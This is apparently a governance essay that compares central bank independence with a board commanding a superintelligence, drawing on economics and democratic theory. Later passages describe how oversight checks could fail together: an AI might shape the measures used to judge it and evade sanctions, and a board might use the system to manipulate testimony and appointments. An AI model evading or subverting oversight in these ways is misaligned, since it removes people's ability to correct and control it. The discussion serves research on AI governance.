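In the 1990s the economist Adam Posen argued that laws making central banks independent and low inflation both result from the influence of groups that dislike inflation, above all the financial sector. Monetary policy always has winners and losers, so an independent bank needs political support. Without that support the government would interfere with the bank, but a government that had it would keep inflation low even if the bank were not independent. Posen built an index of how strongly each country's financial sector opposed inflation and how much it could influence policy. As Campillo and Miron summarise his results, the index predicted both independence and inflation, and independence no longer predicted inflation once he controlled for the index.

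Posen gave Campillo and Miron his data, and they found that financial opposition explained little of the variation in inflation between countries. His own result may also have a statistical explanation. When two factors are correlated, a regression tends to attribute their effect to the one measured more accurately, and Mangano's comparison suggests that the measures of independence are quite inaccurate. But Posen's argument doesn't require the opposition to inflation to come from bankers. Jacques Delors, a former president of the European Commission, said, "Not all Germans believe in God, but they all believe in the Bundesbank." A government facing those voters would have had good reason to leave the bank alone whatever the law required.

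The timing of reforms also makes their effect hard to isolate. Argentina tied its currency to the dollar shortly before it made its central bank independent, and inflation in Bolivia and Chile began to fall before their reforms. In such cases the new statute was probably one part of a wider campaign against inflation. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore say that their estimates describe the whole package of policies and show correlation rather than cause. They did check the countries where reform seemed to work, and found that inflation was not generally falling already five years before reform. Athanasopoulos and colleagues try to isolate the effect of reform with instrumental variables, a method that uses some outside influence on whether a country reforms. The method works only if that influence affects inflation only through reform. They get similar results, which makes a causal effect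 more likely, though nobody can fully test that condition.

Posen's argument raises the problem of who would defend the model board. Lenders lose money from inflation year after year, and can see every month whether the central bank is protecting them. A board commanding a superintelligence would have no such obvious constituency. The opposition party would want the board to stay independent, but might change its mind if it won an election. Investors with a contractual share of the system's earnings would defend the board as long as it paid them, and might not care much what else it did.

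### Where the law is weak

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, politicians use harmful policies such as inflation to reward groups whose support they need, and a reform such as central bank independence makes those policies harder to use. The reform achieves little where courts, legislatures and voters already restrain politicians, because inflation is already low, as it was in Britain before the Bank of England became independent in the late 1990s. It also achieves little where nothing restrains politicians, because they can ignore it. In 1995 Zimbabwe gave its central bank its own budget and made control of inflation its sole objective, but Robert Mugabe's government later resorted to hyperinflation when it ran out of other ways to reward the army and its key supporters. Reform should therefore reduce inflation most in countries where politicians are only partly restrained.

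They tested this on 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, using a seven-point score for the constraints on each country's executive. Across all 52, inflation fell a little after reform, but the fall was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the countries that changed their laws during the period, those with middling constraints had a fall of about 24 points from the sample's average inflation of 58%. From the median of 8%, the same estimate implies a fall of 11 points, which would take inflation below zero. Countries with strong constraints showed no fall.

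The results for countries with weak constraints are less clear. Most tests found no effect, but some found a fall in inflation, and the difference between weak and middling constraints was often too small to be reliable. The sample also leaves out Africa, so Zimbabwe is an illustration from outside the data. The statistical evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that reform adds little where politicians already face strong constraints than for the claim that it fails where constraints are weak.

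Other studies also find that politics matters, though they divide countries differently. Bodea and Hicks argued in 2015 that the benefits of independence depend on democratic institutions. Jung and colleagues likewise find the strongest effect on money growth in democracies. Yet Athanasopoulos and colleagues find larger effects on inflation in developing countries, where the law is often weaker. These findings may be compatible, because a developing country can be democratic, and a country that starts with high inflation can reduce it by more. Athanasopoulos and colleagues' comparison is also rough, because it counts every 2023 OECD member as advanced, including Colombia and Turkey.

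A statute can be expected to predict less where law is weak, because the index records only what the text promises. A promise of tenure protects a governor only if a dismissed governor can go to court, the court is willing to rule against the president, and the president obeys. Two countries with identical statutes get the same score even if only one has such courts. Rogoff, in a passage reproduced in The Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*, writes that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking". Jung and colleagues point to case studies from many countries in which governments removed governors before their terms ended.

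Reforms that outsiders ask for may be especially fragile. The International Monetary Fund sent a mission to advise Zimbabwe on its central bank law in the year the law changed, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that reforms imposed from outside may work less well than those with support at home. A government that created the model board mainly to reassure its rivals would face the same danger, since there might be nobody at home to object if it took back command.

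Even when central bank reform works, politicians can turn to other policies to favour particular groups. Colombia's central bank became independent in 1991, and inflation fell. A few years later, President Ernesto Samper was fighting to stay in office after news broke that a drug cartel had helped pay for his campaign. He could no longer have the central bank give cheap credit to favoured firms, as governments had in the 1970s, so his government gave large wage increases to public employees, especially teachers, who had a powerful union. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the seesaw effect. They find some evidence that government spending rose after reform in the middling countries, though it is weaker than their evidence on inflation.

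### From inflation to command

The record of central bank independence only partly supports the case for the model board. A supporter might argue that independence has usually gone with lower inflation, often by several percentage points, with no visible harm to growth or jobs, so a board insulated from politicians should also make better use of a superintelligence.

The size of the effect does not carry over to a superintelligence, because the 3.7 points are an amount of inflation and cannot be converted into wars avoided or elections protected. Even within monetary policy, the figure depends on where a country starts, as the two readings of the 24-point estimate show. There is also no reason to expect that insulation would again come without drawbacks, since none of the central banks in the studies could have done as much harm as a board in command of a superintelligence.

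Economists can compare central banks because inflation is a single monthly number that means roughly the same thing in Canada and Chile. Nobody has a similar measure of how well someone has used a superintelligence. Suppose the model board uses the system to develop new medicines and leaves a border dispute alone. An economist might count the lives the medicines saved, but would have no agreed way to weigh those lives against a war the system might have prevented or started.

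Even with an agreed measure, there would be almost nothing to compare. Athanasopoulos and colleagues have half a century of data on 155 countries, and economists still argue about cause. There may be only one superintelligence, or a few whose owners react to one another. A good first few years would also be weak evidence that a board was safe. A board with a 1% chance each year of giving a disastrous instruction would get through five years without disaster 95% of the time, and a board with a 10% chance would do so 59% of the time.

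Central bankers can also recover from their mistakes and learn from them. A country that lets inflation reach 15% can bring it down again, though only through a painful recession. The cross-country studies rely on this when they average inflation over decades, which gives a few bad years little weight against many good ones. An average is the wrong statistic for judging command of a superintelligence if a single instruction could permanently disable an opposition or start a nuclear war. Trust in central banks also grows slowly. A reform that needs ten years to take full effect may be good enough for controlling prices, but the most important instructions to a superintelligence might come in its first month.

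The finding that insulation depends on other institutions to defend it does carry over. It rests on the point about courts as well as on regressions, and that point applies as much to a board that commands a superintelligence as to one that sets an interest rate. The seesaw effect is also likely to carry over. A president who lost command of the superintelligence would still have the police, the army and any less capable AI systems the government owned, and might rely on them more.

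The model board may add little if Congress and the courts are strong enough to stop a president from misusing the system, and if they aren't, they may also be too weak to protect the board. The board would help most between these extremes, where a president could quietly misuse a system under direct control but would hesitate to openly defy a statute to get that control. Such cases surely exist. For example, a president might have the system dig up damaging information about a senator but be unwilling to send soldiers to remove the board.

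Most rich democracies have strong institutions, but that does not settle where those countries would fall. Their institutions have been strong enough to keep inflation moderate, but the temptation with a superintelligence is larger. The institutions might also weaken. Acemoglu and colleagues average each country's constraints over 1972–2004 and treat the result as a lasting trait. This is sensible for monetary policy reforms, because control of interest rates does not let anyone dissolve a supreme court. Command of a superintelligence might let the board do so, or a president who seized control of it.

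## Whether the task can be written as a mandate

The third premise of the argument for the model board is that the law can state the board's task as a mandate. Economists have developed several tests for which jobs a democracy should give to unelected officials. The tests sometimes disagree, but together they show which parts of the board's work a mandate could cover.

### Who should decide what

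In 1994, Alan Blinder left the White House staff to become vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. At the White House, discussions of a policy's merits soon turned to interest groups and congressional chairmen, but people at the Fed rarely mentioned them. His *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) gives three reasons for leaving interest rates to the Fed: the subject is technical, the effects take a long time to appear, and the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit. Blinder notes that tax policy has the same features, yet Congress keeps control of it.

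Blinder asks how far a decision depends on expertise rather than values, how much it needs a long view, and whether it affects most people alike or creates particular winners and losers. Decisions that create winners and losers attract the most lobbying, which is a reason to give them to experts, but choosing the winners is a value judgment, which is a reason to give them to politicians. In tax policy, Blinder would therefore have Congress decide whether to tax income or consumption and how to share the burden, and have an independent tax authority design the details. He offers this as an illustration rather than a firm recommendation, and he insists that Congress must be able to take the power back.

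Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), explain why the two kinds of official behave differently. In their model, the result of a policy is the sum of the official's ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the total. A bureaucrat wants to look able, because future employers or posterity will judge him on it. A politician only wants a result good enough to get him re-elected. Let s be the standard deviation of ability across possible officials and n the standard deviation of luck. If looking able is worth as much to the bureaucrat as office is to the politician, the reward for a little extra effort is

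s² / (s² + n²) for the bureaucrat, and 1 / √(2π(s² + n²)) for the politician,

where π is the number 3.14. On an easy job most people are about equally able. With s = 0.5 and n = 1, the bureaucrat's reward is 0.2 and the politician's 0.36, so the politician works harder. On a hard job, with s = 2, the figures are 0.8 and 0.18. A good result now reveals a lot about the bureaucrat's ability, so he works for it, while the politician's re-election depends more on whether he happens to have the talent.

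The bureaucrat and the politician both work less when luck matters more, and Alesina and Tabellini don't conclude from this that either is generally preferable. But their formulas imply that extreme noise hurts the bureaucrat more. If n rises to 20 on the hard job, the bureaucrat's reward falls to 0.01 and the politician's to 0.02. A board whose results nobody could tell from luck would have almost no career reason to do its job well.

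They also consider redistribution, modeled as dividing a cake among three voters. A politician gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. The two winners cannot be sure a challenger would include them, so they tolerate some incompetence and he works less. A bureaucrat's reputation depends on the size of the cake, so he works as hard as before, and he can divide it equally if the law tells him to. Voters who do not know whether they will be in the majority prefer a bureaucrat under such a law. If his division would be arbitrary, cautious voters prefer the politician, who gives a share to two of the three. In either case, the politician would rather keep the task himself, because dividing the cake helps him stay in office.

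Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) examines a different danger, that an elected official may do what is popular even when she knows it is wrong. In the model, an official makes two decisions, each between two options. Voters have a hunch about which option is better, and the hunch is right with probability p. The official knows which option is better, and she shares the voters' interests with probability c. Voters can remove her after the first decision if she is a politician, but not if she is a judge.

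Suppose p is 0.6 and c is 0.7. Over two decisions, a referendum produces 1.2 correct decisions on average and a judge 1.4. A politician who cares mostly about keeping her seat follows the voters' hunch the first time and her own view the second, which gives 1.3. A politician who cares more about the decision follows her own view both times, and voters re-elect her only if her first choice was the popular one. Because a popular choice is some evidence that she shares their interests, the average rises to 1.44.

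Politicians are most likely to care more about getting a decision right than about keeping their seats when the decision is momentous, so Maskin and Tirole leave the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, to elected officials rather than judges. They leave technical decisions to unelected officials, because a politician who plans to follow the voters' hunch has no reason to study the question. They would also give unelected officials less discretion than elected ones, because voters cannot remove them for what their choices reveal about them.

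Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks Blinder's reasoning could put unelected officials in charge of almost everything. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that expertise alone does not justify independence, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. A commitment problem is a better reason, but such problems occur in every part of government, so he adds that unelected officials should not make big choices about distribution or basic values.

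Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full conditions from Tucker's book *Unelected Power*:

- The legislature can specify the goal.
- Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
- There is a commitment problem.
- People are confident that the instruments work, and experts outside the agency can judge them.
- The agency makes no big choices about distribution or values, and none that materially shift political power.
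- The legislature can oversee the agency.
- Society can reward officials with esteem for sticking to the goal.

Tucker also wants an objective that outsiders can monitor, and a strict order of priority if there are several objectives. Even the Fed does not meet every condition. Its employment and inflation goals are not ranked, and Money and Banking points out that outsiders cannot easily judge how well it protects the financial system, partly because information about individual banks is confidential. Money and Banking still finds the case for the Fed's independence compelling. Failing one condition therefore need not rule out delegation, though failing the condition about political power is worse than leaving goals unranked.

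### Five decisions a commander would face

The tests give different results for different uses of a superintelligence, and often for different parts of the same decision.

| Decision | Result | What the board could decide | What it should leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power to give medical research | Passes in part | Which projects share a fixed total | The total |
| Who gets a scarce new treatment | Passes only with a rule in law | Who qualifies under the rule | The rule |
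| Whether to answer a foreign cyberattack | Fails | Who did it, and defensive steps listed in advance | Retaliation |
| Whether to help police identify protesters | Fails | Nothing on its own initiative | The law, and each request under it |
| Whether to let the system build its successor | Fails | Whether a plan meets a set pace or standard | The pace and the standard |

Tucker would let elected politicians decide how much computing power goes to medicine rather than defence or energy, because that is a budget decision. Once the legislature has fixed medicine's share, choosing among projects is much closer to work that unelected officials already do. Blinder notes that Congress does not usually decide which approaches to cancer research are most promising. The work is hard and slow to show results, and a politician may prefer research that produces results before an election, so the case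 for the board is good on every theory. The board would still need a measure of success, such as years of healthy life gained. That measure favours young patients over old ones and probably common diseases over rare ones, so the legislature should choose the measure.

Dividing a million doses among three million patients raises the same problem as dividing the cake. A lottery treats patients equally, while giving priority to the young may save the most years of life. Expertise cannot settle which is fairer, and Tucker's rule against distributional choices would bar the board from deciding. Once the law has set the rule, Alesina and Tabellini's model favors having the board apply it, because a politician would be tempted to send doses where he needs votes. They cite India, where an independent Finance Commission shares revenue among the states by criteria set in advance. Stuti Khemani found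 in 2005 that its transfers matched the aim of equity better than those of a second commission that included politicians. But a more exact rule leaves the board less to decide, and an ordinary health agency could run a lottery.

Retaliation for a cyberattack seems a poor fit for a mandate, although a mandate would help with deterrence. A state wants its enemies to believe that it will hit back, but once an attack has happened, hitting back may only risk a war. A board under orders to retaliate would make the threat credible, but it would also retaliate when doing so was a mistake. Maskin and Tirole would have elected officials make a decision that could lead to war. Alesina and Tabellini's basic model favours bureaucrats here, since foreign policy is difficult and talent for it varies, but they acknowledge that politicians are often in charge of it. In a companion paper they find that politicians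 do better where flexibility is valuable and where one policy affects many others, and both conditions apply to retaliation. Retaliation also fails Tucker's tests, because the law cannot specify the right response in advance and secrecy would stop outsiders from checking the board's choice. When an attack moves too fast for ministers, the board could still take defensive steps listed in the law, such as disconnecting an infected power station.

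The theories differ most on requests to identify protesters. Blinder would leave moral questions to politicians, while Maskin and Tirole worry that a majority would gladly let an unpopular minority be exposed. Suppose that identifying protesters is right in eight cases out of ten and does 1 unit of good each time, but in the other two it does 10 units of harm each time by frightening peaceful opponents out of politics. Agreeing to every request then does a net 1.2 units of harm per request on average. An unelected official who can tell the cases apart, cares about both sides and refuses the harmful requests does an average of 0.8 units of good, though some officials would favour one side.

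That is an argument for courts, which rule on requests from others under laws that others have written. A board that could start surveillance on its own initiative would have far more discretion than Maskin and Tirole's reasoning supports. Tucker's conditions also count against such a board, because an agency that can identify everyone at a demonstration can shift political power.

The commitment argument is strongest for the last decision, whether the system may build its successor, because a government would be tempted to break any promise it had made about the pace. Judging a successor's design would also be highly technical. But the board would presumably command the successor too, so it would be deciding how much power it should have, which Tucker's condition on political power rules out.

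Maskin and Tirole prefer elected officials for momentous decisions, but in their model the advantage comes entirely from voters' chance to remove an official afterwards, and a successor system might leave voters no such chance. With only one decision to make, a politician who follows her own judgment does no better than a judge, and both are right 70% of the time in the example. The legislature could set a pace or a safety standard and have the board apply it. Outsiders could probably check a pace more easily, because with a standard they would have to trust the board's view of what an untested system might do.

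Even if the law divided each decision sensibly, a sole commander would have to weigh the decisions against one another, because computing power used to trace hackers is not available for medicine. Tucker would give one agency several missions only if they are intrinsically connected and each meets his conditions. Each mission would have its own committee, and most of its members would serve on no other. Five committees of seven, with the same three people on all of them, would need 23 people. The committees would still have to decide how much of the system each mission gets, and by Tucker's test elected politicians should make that decision.

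### Three broad mandates

The legislature might give the board one broad aim, such as "prevent irreversible harm", instead of a list of missions. This aim is cautious, and it suits the commitment argument because politicians facing an election may neglect distant disasters. But the board would have to decide how likely a harm must be before it acts, and how far it may go to prevent it. If the board thought that one party's victory carried a 2% chance of permanent dictatorship, it might read the mandate as an order to interfere in the election. The mandate also does not settle whether medicine or defence comes first, since a patient who dies for lack of a drug suffers irreversible harm too.

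The agency would succeed by preventing disasters, and nobody can count the disasters that did not happen. Financial regulators have a milder version of this problem. Tucker suggests giving them a numerical limit on the expected frequency of crises like that of 2008. A similar limit for catastrophes that have never happened would be mostly guesswork.

"Obey the law" limits the board without giving it an aim. The law permits using the system to cure malaria or to compose operas. It may also have gaps where legislators relied on human limits without thinking about it. For example, a police officer may look at the people in a public square, and there may be no rule against watching every square in the country at once. The aims that statutes give agencies are often vague. Tucker's lecture *Unelected Power* (2018) quotes the American communications regulator's duty to serve "the public convenience,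 interest, or necessity" and the energy regulator's duty to keep charges "just and reasonable". Such phrases leave a good deal of discretion even to an agency that oversees one industry, and in the model board's statute they would cover almost any use of a superintelligence.

"Benefit all citizens" could mean that every citizen must gain. In that case one loser could block anything, and even a cure for a disease might put somebody out of work. If the board may instead add up gains and losses, it would have to decide when to sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many. Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat can follow an instruction to divide equally because the cake in their model comes in equal slices, unlike a dose of medicine or freedom from surveillance. The phrase also leaves out foreigners, whose reactions may matter a great deal.

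The legislature could rank the three strictly, with the law first, then preventing irreversible harm, then benefit. A strict ranking can work for a central bank because the bank can hit its inflation target and then attend to jobs. The board would never finish preventing irreversible harm, since there would always be some remote danger left to study, so medicine might never get any computing power. The legislature could let the board ignore dangers below a certain size, but somebody would again have to supply a figure.

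The board could also ask the system what the legislators meant. A superintelligence might be very good at working that out, which would help where the legislators agreed. But legislators often settle on vague words because they disagree, and then there is no shared intention to find.

### How a mandate widens

A mandate can also widen without anyone rewriting it. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks cut short-term interest rates almost to zero and then began quantitative easing, creating money to buy bonds and lower long-term rates. The Fed held under $1 trillion of assets before the crisis, about $4.5 trillion by 2015 and almost $9 trillion in 2022. It also made emergency loans to firms outside banking, including the insurer AIG. Congress had not changed the Fed's goals of stable prices and maximum employment, and the Fed could cite those goals to justify its purchases.

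Tucker (2022) describes in *Fiscal, Monetary and Macroprudential Regimes* how politicians encourage this. After a severe economic shock, the finance minister and the central banker agree that the economy needs both government spending and lower interest rates. Once the banker leaves, the minister's advisers list the colleagues, donors and party members who will object to the spending. When the minister asks what will happen if the government does nothing, the advisers correctly answer that the central bank will do more, because its mandate obliges it to try. The government can therefore choose first to do nothing and leave the central bank to respond.

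Once politicians and central bankers both understand how this works, politicians can leave other tasks to the bank. They may argue that a bank able to steer credit towards economic recovery can also steer it towards good causes. Some central bankers enjoy the acclaim, which weakens the incentive that makes independence work. That incentive, which Tucker takes from Alesina and Tabellini, is officials' desire for a reputation for doing their job well. A central banker famous for fighting climate change may not much mind being known for letting inflation rise.

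Tucker does not object to all bond purchases. Buying government bonds mostly changes the form of the state's debt, but when a central bank buys private assets, the state takes on new risks, and unelected officials decide which ones. He also criticises lending to fundamentally bankrupt firms, because it moves losses from one group of creditors to another.

He thinks central banks misdescribed their huge purchases of March 2020, when the pandemic had frozen bond markets. If they had presented the purchases as a temporary rescue of those markets, they might have bought much less and sold the bonds once trading recovered. Instead they kept buying well into 2021 and came to look like an arm of government finance. Governments also lost a chance to lock in low long-term interest rates, because central banks bought the fixed-rate bonds with money on which they owe a variable rate.

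In a 2017 exchange that Tucker quotes, the economist Larry Summers argues that the commitment argument loses its force when inflation is too low rather than too high, and that deciding who gets credit is normally a job for democratic institutions. Tucker replies that elected politicians would have struggled to supply the stimulus needed after 2008, because low interest rates were unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and because people would not have trusted politicians to refrain from inflating away the public debt.

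His defence of monetary independence is reasonable, but the same game would be much harder to contain with the model board. A central bank can do only a limited amount by creating money, and ministers know it cannot build a hospital. A board with a superintelligence could at least attempt most of what a government does. If Congress could not agree on how to pay for hospital beds in an epidemic, its leaders would know that a board with a mandate to prevent irreversible harm had to step in. Each time, the board would take on more work without a vote to authorize it.

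Tucker proposes that, in an emergency, an agency should consult elected representatives before using a lawful power in a way that nobody had contemplated. He thinks the European Central Bank should have done so. Such occasions are rare for a central bank, but they might come every week for a board in command of a new kind of system. Consulting politicians that often would take away most of the board's independence, while not consulting them would leave its seven members to decide for themselves how far their mandate went.

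### Copies of the central bank

Attempts to copy the central bank in other areas of policy have mostly produced advisory bodies. Blinder's tax authority was never created, nor was a similar one proposed by the Business Council of Australia in 1999. Many countries instead have fiscal councils, which publish forecasts and judge budgets. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010, assesses whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal targets, but ministers still propose the taxes.

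Climate policy has a commitment problem, because a company that builds a low-carbon steelworks needs to know that carbon will still be expensive in twenty years. Economists have therefore proposed carbon central banks, which would adjust the supply of emission permits much as a central bank adjusts interest rates. Britain's Climate Change Committee, set up under a 2008 law, only recommends limits on emissions, which ministers set with Parliament's approval. Since 2019, the European Union has used a formula to withdraw permits from its market when the surplus passes a threshold.

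One reason to keep such bodies advisory is that climate and tax policy create clear winners and losers. Tucker adds that few people want high inflation, while opinion on environmental policy is divided, so environmental policy has no settled goal to delegate. Maskin and Tirole give a reason why an unelected adviser can still be useful. Voters choose better when somebody tells them how well a politician has done, and a monitor who had to win elections might pander as much as the politician does.

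Alesina and Tabellini's less flattering explanation is that politicians keep redistribution because it wins votes. The American base-closing commission is consistent with this. Congress could not agree on which military bases to shut, so it had a commission draw up a list and kept only a single vote on the whole list. Blinder observes that Congress may be eager to give up power when the job is to share out pain. With a superintelligence, politicians would probably let the board decide matters such as who must wait for a scarce drug, and keep the uses of the system that win votes. The board might then have a workable mandate without commanding the system.

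## The democratic deficit

Even with a clear mandate, the board would hold power that voters had little control over, which political scientists call a democratic deficit. Critics may object that citizens did not choose the board's members, that they cannot understand or contest its decisions, or that they cannot dismiss it. People often treat these objections as one, but each needs a different remedy. Electing the seven members, for example, would let citizens choose them but would not make the board's decisions easier to understand.

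Voters don't directly choose the board's members, but they don't choose the secretary of defense either. The president nominates and the Senate confirms both, so the lack of a direct vote is a weak objection by itself. The main difference is how recently voters had a say. The secretary of defense answers to a president elected within the past four years. If every board member serves a full term, the average member took office about seven years ago, when today's 24-year-olds were too young to vote.

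Elected governments do not always do what citizens want. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI guardrails. This does not show that the public would welcome the model board, since people who trust experts to set guardrails may not want them in command. Democrats and independents in the survey also had markedly less trust in the government, probably because Republicans were running it, so some of the preference for experts may not last if another party takes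 power.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Plato thought that wise and virtuous guardians should govern. The political scientist Robert Dahl spent much of his career arguing against this idea, which he considered the main rival to democracy. Dahl (1998) points out in *On Democracy* that modern supporters of guardianship need not deny that everyone's interests count equally. They claim only to know better how to serve those interests, much as a doctor knows better than a patient how to treat an illness.

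Dahl replies that a patient who trusts a doctor still decides whether to have the operation, and the doctor cannot imprison a patient who refuses. Governing also means choosing between good goals that conflict, which no science can do. Guardians would have to resist the temptations of power for as long as they held it. Someone would need to choose the first guardians and their successors, and find a way to remove the bad ones.

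In a lecture on nuclear weapons, published in Spanish as *Las armas nucleares* (1985), Dahl tested this view on the policy he thought gave guardianship its best support. He imagined a choice between two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, it will kill virtually every American. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of Americans. Dahl held that this choice can have no expert answer.

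He also doubted that the experts were very good at the technical part. American planners had put several warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre for North American air defence had no reliable emergency power supply.

A superintelligence would weaken this last argument, since it would presumably remember the generator. It might even calculate the exact odds of war under each strategy. But choosing a strategy would still be a moral decision, and there is no reason to think seven board members would make it better than anyone else.

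The philosopher David Estlund concedes more to the guardians, allowing that they may have superior knowledge. According to Rost (2026) in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone who knows more has authority over others. An official who reliably produced better policies would still need some other basis for a right to impose them. The model board's members would not even be the experts, because the system would have most of the expertise, so their right to command could come only from the law that gave it to them.

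Dahl accepts delegation in principle, but in the lecture he distinguishes delegated authority, which the people can take back, from alienated authority, which they can recover only by revolution. The Fed's authority is delegated, because Congress can repeal the Federal Reserve Act. The model board's authority would be delegated only if the system obeyed whoever the law currently names. If engineers built it to obey only the board and its chosen successors, the people would have alienated their authority, even if the statute allowed repeal.

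### Power that nobody controls

Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. On his view, as Rost explains it, one party dominates another if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not it ever does. In the traditional example, a slave with a kind master may never be beaten but is still a slave. A board that cured diseases and never acted against a political opponent would still dominate citizens if only its members' goodwill restrained it.

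This is a serious objection to the model board, but it applies equally to a president in sole command. A president could also interfere at will, and might use the system to escape the next election, which is voters' main control. Pettit's test therefore favours whichever arrangement leaves less power uncontrolled. A supporter of the board could cite him, provided that somebody actually controls the board.

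The legislature is the obvious check on the board, since it creates the board and can abolish it. Rost notes that legislators occasionally change a central bank's mandate. In the United States, however, a president who liked the board could veto its repeal. Overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses, so 34 senators could block it. Citizens who turned against the board might need to win several elections before they could abolish it.

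Abolition would also come too late for some decisions. When an ordinary government fails, citizens can vote it out, as Tucker says in The Regulatory Review, but they cannot vote out unelected officials. Even an election could not undo some decisions. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* observes that if a few Indian leaders started a nuclear war that no one wanted, the country's 1.4 billion people could not reverse or contest the decision. The power to dismiss officials can still deter them from such acts, but only if they expect that someone will be able to use it afterwards.

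Defenders of the board can also point out that most democracies accept constitutional courts, which are unelected and overturn laws that majorities have passed. But courts wait for someone to bring a case, publish their reasons and depend on others to enforce their rulings. Tucker describes central banking as a third pillar of unelected power, beside the judiciary and the military. Judges have protected jobs but command no troops, and generals take orders from elected officials. The model board would have the same job protection as judges while controlling more force than any general.

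A better defence is that a majority may bind itself to protect later majorities. A constitution that guarantees elections restricts today's winners so that somebody else can win tomorrow. A law that forbids anyone to use the system against the opposition does the same and is not undemocratic. This defence justifies limits on command much better than it justifies giving command to a board. Handing the system to a board for decades takes many decisions away from the later majorities the legislature meant to protect, while a ban on interference in elections leaves them free to decide everything else.

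### Checks that fail together

The complaint that citizens cannot understand or contest the board's decisions raises a problem older theories of democracy did not have to consider. Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that these theories tacitly assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly similar power, and he examines what happens when they do not.

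Rost follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctionability. Central banks publish minutes, their heads testify before legislatures, and politicians choose who leads them next. Each check can work when another is weak. Even if nobody can understand a bank's minutes, its governor still has to answer to a committee whose economists can see whether inflation is on target.

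Rost then imagines an AI system, far more capable than any human institution, that itself holds authority over a limited area such as treaty compliance. Humans can override it and must periodically renew its powers. He assumes it at least tries to do its job. Even so, legislators could not fully follow its reasons or tell how much it had contributed to a good result. It might anticipate and shape the measures they used to judge it, and they could not be sure that any sanction would work on a system clever enough to evade it. All three checks weaken together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system.

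Suppose each of three checks misses a serious abuse one time in five. All three would miss the same abuse one time in 125 if they fail independently, but could miss it as often as one time in five if they all fail for the same reason.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that humans could not follow even with full access to it. His example of the hidden kind is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit new crimes. Its developer treated the workings as a trade secret, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it in sentencing only with warnings about its limits. Disclosing the workings would have solved that problem, but Rost thinks disclosure would not be enough for a superintelligence, because its advantage would come from reasoning that people cannot do.

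He may overstate this, because people can often check an answer without understanding the method behind it. If the system designs a vaccine in a way no biologist can follow, an ordinary clinical trial will still show whether the vaccine works. But no similar trial can test a forecast that a neighbouring country will attack next spring unless somebody stops it.

Much of Rost's argument does not apply to the model board, because in his case an AI governs, whereas the board's members are people. They think like the senators who question them, and can say what they told the system to do and why. A legislature can also replace them when their terms end, while Rost observes that replacing personnel has no counterpart when the official is not a person. He thinks institutional reform cannot cure domination that comes from a gap in ability, but the board's power would come from a legal right to give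 instructions, and a legislature can redesign that right.

The problem returns when the members rely on the system for advice. Suppose they tell a Senate committee that they disabled a foreign satellite because the system predicted an attack. The senators understand the explanation, but neither they nor the members can test the prediction. Everyone is then trusting the system, much as in Rost's case.

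The checks could also fail together, whatever the members' intelligence, because the board would command the only system capable of checking its work. It could have the system choose which figures to publish, write persuasive testimony and find out which senators wanted to replace a member. That would let the board undermine transparency, testimony and appointments as checks on its power. Congressional auditors with a capable AI system of their own could help, at least with work that did not require a system as capable as the board's.

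### From legislature to board to machine

The legislature delegates to the model board through a mandate, and the board delegates to the system through instructions. An instruction rarely settles everything, so even an obedient system has gaps to fill. A system told to design a vaccine against a particular virus makes few policy decisions, but one told to reduce the risk of pandemics has to choose between funding research, closing borders and watching laboratories. The broader the instruction, the more policy the system makes itself, and the closer the arrangement comes to the one Rost describes.

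American administrative law has long dealt with legislatures that delegate to bodies more expert than themselves. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests applying its rules to delegation to AI systems. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. A court may not know enough to judge whether an agency's decision was correct, but it can check that the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented later. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and take public comments. Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons too, and would perhaps reserve some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, for humans or for AI under close human direction.

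These rules would require the model board to state a purpose and limits in every instruction and to keep a record that a court could read. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to see more of an AI system's reasons than anyone can see of an official's. Rost is less optimistic, since current methods identify individual features inside a model without explaining its decisions. An obedient system would presumably report its reasons honestly if its commander told it to. Since only the board has command, the statute would have to require the board to ask for those reasons and to show the answers to someone else.

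Secrecy would limit all of this. A board that invited public comment on its answer to a cyberattack would warn the attacker. In an early essay on atomic energy, Dahl wrote that secrecy had put decisions of great magnitude in the hands of a few people (passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). A closed court or committee could still examine the record, but citizens would have to trust its account of what it found.

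### Presidents and state governors

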